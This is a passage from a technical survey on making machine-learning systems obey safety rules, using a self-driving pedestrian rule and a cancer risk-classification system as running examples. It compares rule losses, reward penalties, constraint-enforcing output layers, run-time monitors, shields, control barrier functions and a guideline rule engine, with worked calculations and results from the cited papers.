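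They measured compliance first with an attack, which searched for a violation near each test image, and then with a formal verifier, which tried to prove that no possible input within the same range violated the rule. One task was to read the visible faces of a die, with the rule that exactly one face of each opposite pair is visible. The table gives averages over five training runs for some of the logics.

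| Rule loss | Accuracy | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 25.6% | 6.2% |
| DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 84.4% | 92.2% | 5.9% |
| STL | 82.9% | 41.8% | 10.6% |
| QLL | 82.5% | 51.5% | 14.7% |

The verifier could prove compliance for no more images after Łukasiewicz training than after training without the rule, even though Łukasiewicz training looks very successful when judged by the attack. For the Łukasiewicz model, the verifier found violations on about 86 percent of the images and ran out of time on 8.1 percent. The attack probably missed these violations because it followed the gradient of the same loss that had trained the model. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, that gradient vanishes as soon as the rule is satisfied, so it cannot guide the search towards a nearby violation. The 25.6 percent for the model without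 a rule loss comes from an attack that used QLL, so it should not be compared directly with the 92.2 percent. Developers who train with a rule loss should test with a method that does not depend on that loss.

Other tasks gave better results. For photographs of clothes and shoes, the researchers required every item of clothing to score higher in its own class than in any footwear class, and vice versa. QLL raised the verified share from 19.0 to 87.2 percent, while accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.2 percent. On a harder rule for digits, the verifier proved compliance for none of the test images with any fuzzy logic and for 46 percent with QLL, although the QLL results varied widely between runs. Flinkow and colleagues designed QLL themselves, and they describe the experiments as purely demonstrative because the models, data and rules are so simple. The results are good evidence that the choice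 of formula matters, but they provide little evidence of how much a rule loss would help in a real car.

### Penalties and limits in the reward

In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the car accelerates with a pedestrian in its path. Suppose accelerating earns 2 points for progress and the penalty is 5 points. If the chance that a pedestrian is in the path is p, accelerating changes the reward by 2 − 5p on average, so the car gains by accelerating whenever p is below 40 percent. A penalty of 200 points lowers this threshold to 1 percent, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. The penalty therefore in effect sets how much risk the car takes to make progress.

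It's hard to say in advance which penalty is right. Developers can set a limit on the average cost instead and let training find the penalty. Let R be the average reward, C the average number of violations and d the limit. Training then maximises R − λ(C − d), where λ is now called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, it updates λ according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a step size. With a limit of 0.01, a measured cost of 0.05 and a step size of 10, λ rises by 0.4 and violations become more expensive. If the cost later falls to 0.004, λ drops by 0.06 and the car can pursue its other goals more freely. When this works, λ settles at a value where the cost is close to the limit. A safety engineer can derive a limit from a tolerable rate of harm, which is much harder to do for a penalty of 5 or 200.

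As with test scores, C should be an average over the frames or encounters in which the rule applies. If C averages over all frames and a pedestrian is in the path in one frame out of a thousand, a car that breaks the rule in every such frame still meets a limit of 0.001. If the limit is zero, λ can never fall and keeps rising as long as any violation occurs, so the car may end up hardly moving. Even a zero limit does not make the rule a hard constraint. *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026), a paper on vehicle path planning, classes Lagrangian methods as soft because they do not guarantee compliance once the model is in use.

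Rewards have one advantage over a loss on the model's own probabilities. A simulator stores each pedestrian's position, so it can apply the penalty whether or not the model detects the person, and missing a pedestrian no longer reduces the penalty. This advantage disappears if developers compute the penalty from the model's own detections, as they may have to when they train on recordings from real roads.

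### Right action, wrong concept

A model can follow a rule in every training example and still attach the wrong meaning to the rule's terms, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The driving system mentioned earlier, which represents pedestrians as red lights, is an example. Such shortcuts can easily arise when training checks only whether the car stops. Suppose it must stop for a red light, a pedestrian or both. The model has to describe a scene with neither as empty, since the car should drive on. It can describe each of the other three kinds of scene as "red light", "pedestrian" or "both", because all three descriptions make the car stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of describing the four kinds of scene that all produce perfect driving, and only one of them is correct.

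Labelling the concepts helps to narrow down the 27 mappings from scenes to concepts, while more data of the same kind does not, because all 27 fit any number of such examples. If annotators mark what is present in scenes with only a red light and in scenes with only a pedestrian, three mappings remain, and these differ only in how they describe scenes with both.

Marra and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which a model sees three handwritten digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. The model can satisfy this rule by labelling every image as zero. In a more common version of the task, it learns from pairs of digits and their correct sum, which rules out that solution. The choice of fuzzy formula still affects accuracy on the individual digits, which in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) ranged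 from 82.9 percent with the Gödel formula to 91.7 percent with the product formula.

The same paper tests for shortcuts by withholding the labels for one digit, such as 6, and relying on a rule about rotated images, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The model can satisfy the rule by recognising the 6 or by failing to recognise the rotated image as a 9, so the paper measures these separately, along with overall accuracy. The equivalent for the pedestrian rule is to report how often the car held back because it had detected the person, and how often the rule counted as satisfied only because the car had failed to detect them.

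### Does a rare trigger defeat training?

Dai and colleagues argue that training-time methods need enough examples of the cases a rule covers, and that medicine often lacks them. Their system, EndoGov, assigns patients with endometrial cancer to risk groups. Under current guidelines, a mutation in the gene POLE puts a patient in the low-risk group even if the tumour looks aggressive under the microscope. They expect a model trained for average accuracy to follow the common visual signs and overlook the rare mutation. In their data, three models that combine several kinds of evidence broke a mandatory rule in 6.4 to 7.8 percent of the cases where one applied. EndoGov, which applies the rules with a rule engine, broke one in 0.93 percent of those cases.

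This comparison does not settle the question, because none of the three models was trained with a rule loss or extra examples of the triggers. It shows only what happens when developers do nothing about the rules. The triggers were also not especially rare, since a mandatory rule applied to 224 of the 541 patients, and 48 had the POLE mutation. The models misclassified 9.6 to 11.4 percent of all patients, a slightly higher rate than among those to whom a mandatory rule applied. They may have done worse on the POLE patients, but the combined rate does not separate out that group.

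The argument is sound because frames without a pedestrian teach the model almost nothing about the rule. For semantic loss, the slope for A is P/(1 − PA). If P is 0.01 and A is 0.6, the slope is about 0.01, compared with 1.21 in the running example. Pedestrian frames may also be missing from most of the small batches in which training usually processes examples. If one frame in a thousand shows a pedestrian and each batch has 32 frames, about 97 percent of batches contain no pedestrian frames. A larger λ amplifies the signal from the few pedestrian frames but adds no variety to them. Wang and colleagues likewise say that soft penalties depend on how well the training data cover the relevant cases, and that violations become more likely when conditions in use differ from those in training.

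A worse problem arises when the model misses a real pedestrian. If it gives that person a probability of 0.01, the rule loss is close to zero, as it would be on an empty road. The loss is thus weakest in the frames where the car is most likely to hit someone. Oversampling these frames does not help much if the rule loss is the only training signal in them.

Labelling the pedestrian helps because developers can then set P = 1 in the formula. Semantic loss becomes −ln(1 − A), the ordinary loss for a frame whose correct answer is "do not accelerate". Its slope at A = 0.6 is 2.5, about twice as steep as before, and the model can no longer reduce the loss by lowering P. The label also trains detection directly. Once developers know where the trigger occurs, a rule loss of this kind is equivalent to adding correctly labelled examples, and oversampling those examples increases their effect on training.

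The difficulty is obtaining the labels. Marra and colleagues note that concept-bottleneck models, which must predict named concepts before making a decision, usually need people to label those concepts. Newer versions take the labels from large pretrained models, but they can inherit those models' mistakes. A simulator produces labels automatically and can generate thousands of scenes of children running into the road at night without endangering anyone. But simulated children look and move somewhat differently from real ones, and they appear only in situations that the designers thought to include. Developers therefore still need real recordings of situations that trigger the rule to check whether what the model learned in simulation carries over to real roads.

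## Building the rule into the model's output layer

Better data and a well-chosen loss make violations rarer, but a trained model can still break the rule in a scene unlike any in its training data. Developers can prevent this by adding a final layer that turns every forbidden combination of outputs into a permitted one. The layer is fixed arithmetic, so it enforces the rule even if the model is poorly trained or untrained. However, it constrains only the outputs, which include the model's own estimate of whether a pedestrian is there, so the outputs can satisfy the rule even when that estimate is wrong.

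### A layer for the pedestrian rule

In the running example, P ("pedestrian in the path") is 0.7 and A ("accelerate") is 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5. A layer can replace A with

A′ = min(A, 1 − P)

which here is min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.3, so the car does not accelerate. On an empty road with P at 0.05, the ceiling is 0.95 and A stays at 0.6. P and A′ can never both exceed 0.5, because A′ is at most 1 − P. No setting of the model's parameters can therefore make it report a pedestrian in the path and accelerate.

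This proof depends on the threshold. If developers lower it to 0.3 to catch more pedestrians, and P and A are both 0.6, then A′ is 0.4. Both P and A′ exceed 0.3, so the output breaks the rule. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) avoids this by replacing 1 − P with a function that equals the threshold exactly when P does. For a threshold t and any P above it, the simplest choice is t(1 − P)/(1 − t), which lowers A′ to 0.17 here. An engineer who later changes the threshold but not the layer may lose the guarantee without noticing.

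### Which output gives way

The layer could also satisfy the formula by lowering P instead. It would compute P′ = min(0.7, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4, so the output would no longer contain a pedestrian, and the car would accelerate towards a person the model had detected. A test that compares outputs with the formula would find no violations in either version of the layer.

Researchers usually choose the order of correction for accuracy. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) built a layer that corrects values in an order the user sets, and they prefer to leave alone the values the model most often gets right. That is sensible for synthetic data, but in a car it could protect the wrong output, because the training data contain thousands of examples of ordinary acceleration for every pedestrian in the path. The order affects safety, so it should be chosen in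 the hazard analysis. For this rule, the layer should keep P fixed and change the action. If the pedestrian was really a shadow, the car has only held back for a moment. A rule that required hard braking would need more thought, because braking for something that isn't there can also be fatal.

### Many rules at once

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call their models coherent because the outputs never contradict one another. They started with hierarchies of labels, where, for example, a medical image labelled "stomach" must also be labelled "gastrointestinal system". Their output layer gives the broader label the highest of its own probability and those of the labels beneath it. They prove that the outputs can never violate the hierarchy, whichever network feeds the layer.

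They then extended the layer to rules with several conditions, such as "if the image shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower part". The layer raises the conclusion's probability to at least the lowest probability among the conditions, counting "not B" as 1 minus the probability of B. These rules can only add labels, but developers could still express the pedestrian rule by defining a label "hold back" and writing "if P, then hold back". If "hold back" were at 0.4, the layer would raise it to 0.7, which again leaves 0.3 for acceleration. They exclude rules that depend on one another in a circle through a "not", because such rules may have several solutions or none. For the rest, computation time grows only in proportion to the number of rules. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, later extended the approach to all of propositional logic, including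 rules that forbid labels.

The PiShield software package (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) makes such layers fairly easy to use. A developer lists the rules in a text file, one per line, as logical clauses or linear inequalities. The package builds the layer from the file, and the developer can train the network with it or apply it to the outputs of a finished model. The paper's example file for traffic lights has four rules. One requires a traffic light to have at least one colour, and the other three prohibit it from having two.

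Every line in that file begins with "not a traffic light, or". An output with the labels "red" and "green" but without "traffic light" therefore passes, and a layer could repair an output that has all three labels by removing "traffic light".

In three applications, training with PiShield's layers also improved average performance slightly. On scales from 0 to 1, the scores rose from 0.225 to 0.241 for predicting gene functions, from 0.288 to 0.303 for the *ROAD-R* driving videos and from 0.430 to 0.458 for synthetic tables. The driving result matters most here, because rule losses did not significantly reduce the violations in *ROAD-R*, whereas the layer removes them all without lowering precision.

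### Training through the layer

A layer changes the gradients that reach the network, so training with an ordinary loss function can push the network's values in the wrong direction. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz give an example that fits a scan showing the gastrointestinal system but not the stomach. The network assigns 0.3 to "stomach" and 0.1 to "gastrointestinal system", and the layer raises the second value to 0.3 by copying the first. The ordinary loss falls as the value for "gastrointestinal system" rises, but because that value is now a copy, training wrongly raises "stomach" and leaves the network's own value for "gastrointestinal system" at 0.1. The researchers' adapted loss uses a label's value for a broader label only if the annotators marked both as present, so training lowers "stomach" and raises "gastrointestinal system".

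The pedestrian layer has the same weakness. Suppose a recorded driver accelerated although an annotator had marked a pedestrian in the path. The layer's output for acceleration is 1 − P = 0.3, so the loss for imitating the driver is −ln(1 − P), whose slope with respect to P is 3.33. The slope of the detection loss is −1.43. The sum is positive, so training lowers P, and the model learns to match the driver's action by failing to detect the pedestrian. Developers can remove recordings that break the rule or, as with semantic loss, treat P as a constant inside the layer.

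### Projection for numerical limits

Many outputs are quantities, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, rather than labels. The usual way to keep them within limits is projection, which replaces the raw output with the nearest permitted one.

Suppose a model outputs a braking rate x and a cornering rate y, both in m/s², and on a wet road the tyres can supply x + y ≤ 5. (The real limit is curved, but a straight one keeps the arithmetic simple.) The raw output is (4, 3), which exceeds the limit by 2. The nearest permitted point is (3, 2), because the shortest way back to a straight boundary is at a right angle to it. For one linear limit a·z ≤ b, the general formula is

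z′ = z − a · max(0, a·z − b) / ‖a‖²

The nearest point is not always the safest. Here projection reduces braking by a quarter, possibly with someone standing in front of the car. Developers can keep more of the braking by weighting changes to x more heavily in the distance. If squared changes to x count nine times as much as squared changes to y, the result is (3.8, 1.2). If x may not change at all, it is (4, 1).

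If the raw braking value rises from 4 to 4.1, the excess becomes 2.1 and the unweighted projection moves the output along the boundary from (3, 2) to (3.05, 1.95). If both raw values rise by 0.1, the output stays at (3, 2). Training can therefore shift the output along the limit, but the task loss provides no gradient for raw changes directly toward or away from it. A raw output may drift far outside the limit without affecting the task loss, so DiffSlack adds a penalty on the distance between the raw and corrected outputs.

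With several linear limits, the layer must solve a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, for every output. It computes the gradients from the equations that hold at the solution, without tracing back through every step of the solver. *HardNet* (2024) uses projection in this way, and its guarantee holds from the start of training, whereas formal verification usually checks a finished network. Πnet does the same for convex limits with an iterative method.

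The layer that Stoian and colleagues built for synthetic data needs less computation. It sets one value at a time and moves each only as far as the limits require. For example, if the first of two numbers must be at least as large as the second, and the second must exceed 5, the layer turns (7, 3) into (7, 5.1), where 0.1 is a margin the user chose. Given (3, 3), it can't keep the first number, because no second number could then satisfy both limits. To handle such cases, the software works out before use that the first number must also exceed 5, so the layer outputs (5.1, 5.1). On one of the researchers' datasets, five models broke the limits in more than 95 percent of the records they generated without the layer, and in none of those they generated with it.

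### Permitted regions in several pieces

Projection is simplest when the permitted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. In many driving situations, the permitted region is not convex. For example, if a lorry is about to cross the road between 10 and 20 metres ahead, the car can safely be short of 10 metres or past 20 metres when the lorry arrives, but averaging a plan that stops short with one that gets past may lead to a collision.

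*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes an output layer that enforces rules joining linear limits with "or". If a car's planned position must be either at most 10 metres or at least 20, the layer would move a position of 14 metres back to 10 and one of 16 metres forward to 20. Both results are permitted, but a small change in the raw output near 15 metres switches the car from waiting to crossing. A car that recalculates its plan many times a second might switch back and forth, so developers would need another rule to make it keep to its choice.

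*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles permitted regions made of several convex pieces that change with the input. A second network estimates how far the raw output lies from each piece, and the layer projects the output onto the piece with the lowest estimate. The layer never selects an empty piece, and it leaves the output unchanged if it is already inside a permitted piece. The final output is therefore always permitted, although poor estimates may make the layer move it further than necessary. Chung and Kousik describe this as the first architecture to train under limits of this shape, although Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer already did so for fixed limits. The advance is that the limits can depend on inputs such as the vehicle's current speed.

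The tests used a double integrator, a point on a line whose acceleration the network controls. In the first test, the network had to imitate a given controller while keeping the point's position and speed within a region made of two pieces, which the controller itself sometimes left. A network trained only to imitate the controller matched it very closely, with a loss of 0.000008, but broke the limits. A method that repairs a trained network made it safe, with a loss of 0.8. ShardNet was safe throughout and had a loss of 0.3.

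In the second test, another learned network defined the safe region. Chung and Kousik ran 3,000 ten-step trajectories for each of three such regions. ShardNet produced no violations on the two regions that had passed a formal check. On the unchecked region, 0.667 percent of trajectories broke the safety limits, and in another 0.167 percent the layer at some point found no permitted action. A correction places the output exactly on the edge of the region, where a learned boundary is most likely to be wrong. Developers can reduce this risk by projecting to a point slightly inside the edge.

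### Nonlinear limits and the iteration budget

DiffSlack, from Wang and colleagues, plans a path of 40 points for a car among eight obstacles. Each path must meet 200 limits: 120 on collisions, 40 on curvature and 40 on the spacing between points. Most of these limits are curved, so no simple formula gives the nearest permitted path.

The layer first rewrites each limit g ≤ 0 as an equation, g + s² = 0, where s is an extra number called a slack variable. For example, if two points may be at most 1 metre apart and are 0.84 metres apart, g is −0.16 and s is 0.4. Since s² cannot be negative, any solution of the equation meets the limit. The layer then replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations, solves those, and repeats from the new point. It stops when every equation holds to within 0.001 or after 50 rounds. The network predicts the slack variables along with the path, which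 gives the layer a better starting point.

Wang and colleagues tested several planners on 20,000 simulated scenes, all built to have at least one feasible path.

| Planner | Collision-free paths | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an optimiser | 36.32% | 0.0002 s |
| The same with a penalty for violations | 72.66% | 0.0002 s |
| ENFORCE, another projection layer | 84.05% | 0.11 s |
| DC3, 100 correction steps | 86.44% | 0.20 s |
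| DiffSlack | 93.80% | 0.098 s |
| Hybrid A*, a search method without learning | 98.80% | 12.3 s |

DiffSlack is the best of the learned planners, but about 1,240 of its paths still failed. In some, moving the path away from an obstacle bent it too sharply, and the layer ran out of iterations before it could repair the bend. In others, the network had chosen a route blocked by a cluster of obstacles, and small corrections cannot switch a path to another route. Wang and colleagues call DiffSlack a hard-constraint method, but it enforces the constraint only when the iteration succeeds. Software can immediately tell whether it did by checking the finished path against the 200 limits.

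The tolerance is a minor problem, because a path that passes the stopping test can exceed a spacing limit by at most a millimetre, and developers can tighten the limit by the same amount. Limits that forbid equality, such as "greater than 5", need a margin large enough to change the stored value. The implementation by Stoian and colleagues uses the smallest positive number the machine can store. Taken literally, this margin has no effect at 5, because neighbouring single-precision numbers there are about 0.0000005 apart and the sum rounds back to 5.

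Time is a more serious constraint. DiffSlack takes 0.098 seconds, almost 500 times as long as the network with only a penalty. That is nearly the whole interval between images in a system that processes ten a second, as SMIRK does, and a car at 72 km/h travels about 2 metres in that time. Chung and Kousik also identify the solver as ShardNet's bottleneck.

A car may not follow a permitted path exactly. When Wang and colleagues drove a real car along eight DiffSlack paths, the largest sideways error in each run averaged 15 centimetres. A path that passes 10 centimetres from an obstacle meets the limits, but a car following it might touch the obstacle.

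### Limits of the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that at least one permitted output exists. If the rules conflict, as they may when a pedestrian is ahead and another vehicle is close behind, there is no nearest permitted point and the solver returns an error. ShardNet can detect that every piece is empty, but Chung and Kousik say it then needs a backup controller. Developers should therefore specify a safe fallback for any conflict their checks of the rule base missed.

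Some permitted sets are too complicated to write down. Stoian and Giunchiglia warn that the number of hidden limits their software derives can grow very quickly. In ShardNet's second test, the safe region had between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces, even though the system has only two variables, position and speed. A real car has many more, and Chung and Kousik concede that they have tried only small examples.

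The guarantee also depends on correct inputs. If the model gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.1, the layer's ceiling for A is 0.9, so A stays at 0.6 and the car accelerates without violating the formula. Developers can make the layer more cautious, for instance by setting the ceiling to 1 − 5P (or zero, if that is negative), which stops acceleration once P reaches 0.1. The car will then hesitate more often on empty roads, and it will still hit a pedestrian that the model gives a probability of 0.01.

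Numerical limits can be just as sensitive to errors in their inputs. Under the German safe-distance formula, with the researchers' braking values, a car following another at 108 km/h needs a gap of about 11 metres. If its sensors overestimate the speed of the vehicle ahead by 10 percent, the formula gives 2 metres, and the layer will enforce exactly that gap.

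## Enforcing the rule at run time with monitors and rule engines

An output layer works only with the numbers the model passes to it. Software outside the model can have its own sensors, keep a record of earlier events and control the brakes directly. Engineers can also test it without knowing how the model works. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) use the term "safety bag" for an architecture that keeps a failure of the learned component from putting the whole system in a hazardous state. Designs that use outside software differ in what the software checks and what it does when a check fails.

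### Elektra's rule-based checker

A railway interlocking controls points and signals so that trains never get conflicting routes. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) specified a safety module for Elektra, an electronic interlocking from ITT Austria. The module was an expert system whose only task was to guarantee safety. Its prototype was to contain about 100 to 200 safety assertions, written as if-then rules. One such rule might be "if another train occupies the route, do not clear the signal". So few rules could be enough partly because the module did not have to run the station.

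The first Elektra system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by the time of *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995). The paper describes two channels that use design diversity, meaning they are designed differently so that one design mistake is less likely to affect both. Elektra also uses three copies of its hardware to keep running when a component fails. These copies do not protect against a faulty program, because all three would run it in the same way. Using a rule base to check a conventional program is one way to add design diversity.

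Speed was a serious problem for expert systems in the late 1980s. In *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988) point out that an expert system for process control must work within the time scale of the process, and present techniques behind PAMELA, a rule language for time-critical expert systems. A checker should be judged by its slowest case, since one that usually answers in time may be late in just the complicated situation where someone needs it.

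Railways suit this kind of checker unusually well. The checker gets its facts from equipment that reports which track is occupied and how the points are set, and setting signals to "stop" is nearly always safe. The rule "if a pedestrian is in the path, do not accelerate" has neither advantage, because a learned component has to detect the pedestrian, and a car that does not accelerate may still hit them.

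### Handing control to a trusted controller

In the Simplex design, a monitor selects either the learned model or a simpler, verified controller to drive in each control cycle. It must switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still prevent an accident, so its switching condition is stricter than the safety rule.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 14 metres ahead of a car that travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The model can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the monitor runs ten times a second. In each cycle, the monitor calculates how much room the car would need if the model accelerated as hard as possible for one more cycle and the trusted controller then took over:

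- The car covers 1.0 metre during the cycle and reaches 10.3 m/s.
- It covers another 2.1 metres before the brakes act.
- It needs 10.6 metres to stop.

The total is 13.7 metres, so the model keeps control. If the car does accelerate, the gap in the next cycle is 13.0 metres and the same calculation gives 14.4, so the monitor switches. The car then stops after 12.7 metres, about 30 centimetres short of the pedestrian. If the monitor had switched one cycle later, the car would have needed 13.4 metres to stop and had only 11.9.

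Winther and Fredriksen describe a monitor of this type for upgrading an existing control system with a learned one. They distinguish between checking the model's outputs and monitoring the state of the system. Checking outputs limits the model to commands that the monitor can classify as acceptable, even when another command would be better. Monitoring the state gives the model more freedom, but works only if the state changes slowly enough for the monitor to detect the effect of a command and still intervene.

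If the old controller is also the only protection, Winther and Fredriksen require evidence that the monitor detects a departure from defined bounds and hands control to the old controller before the system becomes unsafe. They also require evidence that the old controller can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the model nor the monitor can make that controller fail. None of this evidence is about the learned model's internals, so developers can replace the model, or even let it keep learning in use, without redoing the safety argument.

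They also suggest that a car can avoid collisions with lidar or radar and simple rule-based logic. This is plausible for solid obstacles in general but less convincing for pedestrians, because radar also detects objects that the car should not brake for. SMIRK, the emergency-braking demonstrator, uses a learned camera component to distinguish pedestrians from these objects. If the monitor needs that component too, developers still have to provide safety evidence for it.

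### Shields that look ahead

A monitor that compares each action with the rule may permit one that leads to a dead end. Developers of a shield rule this out beforehand:

1. They translate the temporal-logic rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whatever history the rule refers to.
2. They combine it with a model of how the car and its surroundings can change, which gives a list of possible states.
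3. They delete the states that break the rule, then every state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeat until nothing more disappears.
4. At run time, the shield permits only actions that lead to a remaining state.

Suppose a car moves between zero and three cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step. It is travelling at speed 2, with four free cells between it and a pedestrian standing ahead. The car could accelerate and move three cells without hitting the pedestrian. But it would then have speed 3 and only one free cell, so even if it braked, it would move two cells in the next step and hit the pedestrian. The shield therefore blocks acceleration and permits the car to hold its speed or brake.

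The deletion step finds this by working backwards. In the first round it deletes speed 3 with one free cell and speed 2 with no free cells, because every action from either state ends in a collision. In the second round it deletes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking from there leads to speed 2 with no free cells, which is already deleted. The third round deletes nothing, so the shield is ready.

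Rules about time add more states to the list. To enforce the three-second halt in the German stop-sign formula at ten steps a second, the automaton needs a counter from 0 to 30, which can multiply the number of states by 31. Marra and colleagues warn that reasoning over longer horizons can substantially increase the computation, and that a shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. The example assumes that the pedestrian stands still. If a pedestrian could appear directly in front of the car at any step, only speeds of 0 and 1 would remain after the deletion. Designers therefore assume less extreme behaviour, such as walking below a maximum speed, and the guarantee no longer holds if someone runs. If designers can only estimate how likely each movement is, the guarantee becomes a probability.

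*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) explains that roboticists adopted outside supervision because a policy that works well on average can still choose an unsafe action in a rare state. A shield can also prevent dangerous trial and error during training.

### Control barrier functions

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a complete list of states is often impractical. A control barrier function replaces the list with a single quantity h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a standing pedestrian, engineers could choose

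h = d − 2 − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance in metres, v the speed and b the braking the car can rely on. The last term is the braking distance, so h is the room left over after the car has stopped two metres short. The controller must never let h fall too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number the engineers choose. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. The distance shrinks at speed v, and v²/(2b) changes at the rate va/b when the acceleration is a. The condition therefore becomes −v − va/b ≥ −αh, or

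a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With v at 10 m/s, b at 5 m/s² and α at 1 per second, the ceiling on acceleration is 4 m/s² at a distance of 30 metres. At 20 metres it is −1 m/s², which means gentle braking, and at 12 metres it is −5 m/s², the full braking the car can rely on. With α at 2 per second, the car may still accelerate at 3 m/s² at 20 metres, so it has to brake later and harder.

The software replaces the model's proposed acceleration with the nearest permitted one, the same projection as in an output layer, but here engineers derive the limit from the car's motion and can show that a permitted action will still exist a moment later. Braking at b always meets the condition as long as h is not negative. That proof fails if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It also assumes continuous correction, so software that updates ten times a second needs an extra margin. If someone steps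 out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, h jumps to −4, so the car is never in a state from which the function can protect them.

| Design | What engineers must supply | What happens when a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bag with rules | Rules about permitted commands or states | The checker blocks the command or sets a safe state |
| Simplex | A verified controller and the states from which it can recover | The verified controller takes over |
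| Shield | A formal rule and a model of possible changes of state | The shield removes or replaces the action |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and the function h | The software changes the command as little as possible |

### EndoGov, a rule engine that makes the decision

In EndoGov, Dai and colleagues' system for endometrial cancer, learned components extract facts about the tumour, and a rule engine decides the risk group wherever a mandatory rule applies. The researchers write this decision as D(x) = G(P(x), R), where P turns the patient's data x into facts, R is the set of rules, and G applies the rules to the facts.

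Three components supply the facts. The first identifies the tumour type by comparing microscope images with an average example of each type, and it was right in 82 percent of cases. The second reads laboratory results for mutations in the gene POLE, defects in mismatch repair (a mechanism that corrects copying errors in DNA), and abnormalities of the protein p53. If the record lacks these results, it infers the molecular type from RNA, which indicates how active each gene is. The third reads the cancer's stage and other clinical entries.

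EndoGov has twelve rules. Seven are mandatory, according to the paper's table of rules, although its discussion section gives the number as five.

| Priority | Trigger | Risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| 2 | Abnormal p53 | High |
| 2 | Abnormal p53 at stage IA, no growth into the uterine muscle | High-intermediate |
| 3 | Deficient mismatch repair at stage II or above | High-intermediate |
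| 4 | Stage III or above | High |
| 4 | Serous, clear-cell or undifferentiated tumour | High |
| 4 | Stage IVB | High |
| 10 | Five rules for the remaining cases | Depends on stage, grade and other features |

The engine finds every rule that matches and applies the one with the lowest priority number. An explicit link marks the second p53 rule as an exception to the first. If other rules with equal priority give different risk groups, the engine chooses the higher one. When no mandatory rule matches, the software applies the remaining rules and consults a language model, GPT-4o, only if its confidence is low. A validator then recomputes the risk group from the extracted facts and corrects any result that contradicts a matching rule. Of 541 patients, 279 received their group from a mandatory rule, and no mandatory rule matched for the other 262.

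The first author translated each relevant entry in the guideline tables into a trigger, an outcome and a priority. Another researcher compared each rule with the source, and they settled disagreements by rereading the guideline text. The procedure is sensible, but it did not include a review by a panel of cancer specialists, and the printed rules contain at least two points that one should examine.

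EndoGov's POLE rule has no stage limit. Joint guidelines from three European societies put POLE-mutated tumours in the low-risk group only up to stage II, according to *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer*. For stages III to IVA, *Unsolved Issues in the Integrated Histo-Molecular Classification of Endometrial Carcinoma* reports that no outcome data exist on leaving out treatment after surgery. As printed, the rule would classify a stage III tumour with a POLE mutation as low-risk, and because it has top priority, it would override the rule for advanced stages.

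The rule for deficient mismatch repair also takes precedence over the rule for advanced stages, so a stage III tumour with this defect would be high-intermediate instead of high. Yet the paper's counts show that the mismatch-repair rule decided no cases. Of the 147 patients with the defect, about 30 must have been among the 279 decided by mandatory rules, and most of those 30 were at stage III or above. The software that produced the results probably ordered these rules differently from the printed table. A solver could list every pair of rules whose triggers overlap and whose outcomes differ, so that a specialist can decide which should take precedence.

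### Separating the rules from the language model

Dai and colleagues compared versions of the system on the same 541 patients, using the same extracted facts. They class 224 of these patients as "trigger-exposed". The violation rate is the share of those 224 who received a different risk group from the one a mandatory rule requires. There are fewer trigger-exposed patients than patients whose group came from a mandatory rule, who number 279.

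| Version | Accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 80.0% | 0.93% |
| Rules, with logistic regression for the other cases | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied to its answer | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with Llama 3.3 | 88.2% | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with Qwen 2.5 | 79.1% | 0.93% |

When the researchers changed the language model, accuracy varied by 15 percentage points but violations did not change. This is strong evidence that compliance comes from the rules. In another test, they paired all 48 patients who had a POLE mutation with contradictory reports of aggressive-looking tissue, and no result changed.

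The table also shows that, for compliance alone, correcting a finished answer did at least as well as putting the rule layer inside the decision process, which counts against Dai and colleagues' claim that the inside layer is better. The inside layer has other benefits, including a record of which facts and guideline clauses led to each decision. A hospital that mainly wants the mandatory rules followed could use the version with logistic regression, which needs no language model and had no violations, and accept lower accuracy on ambiguous tumours.

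Part of EndoGov's advantage over conventional models came from its access to laboratory results, since the conventional models had only numerical summaries of images and genetic data. When the researchers gave two of those models the patient's molecular type directly, their violation rates fell from 7.8 to 3.3 percent and from 7.1 to 1.4 percent, but their accuracy dropped to about 71 percent. Adding a relevant fact should not reduce the accuracy of a properly tuned model, so these versions are weak baselines.

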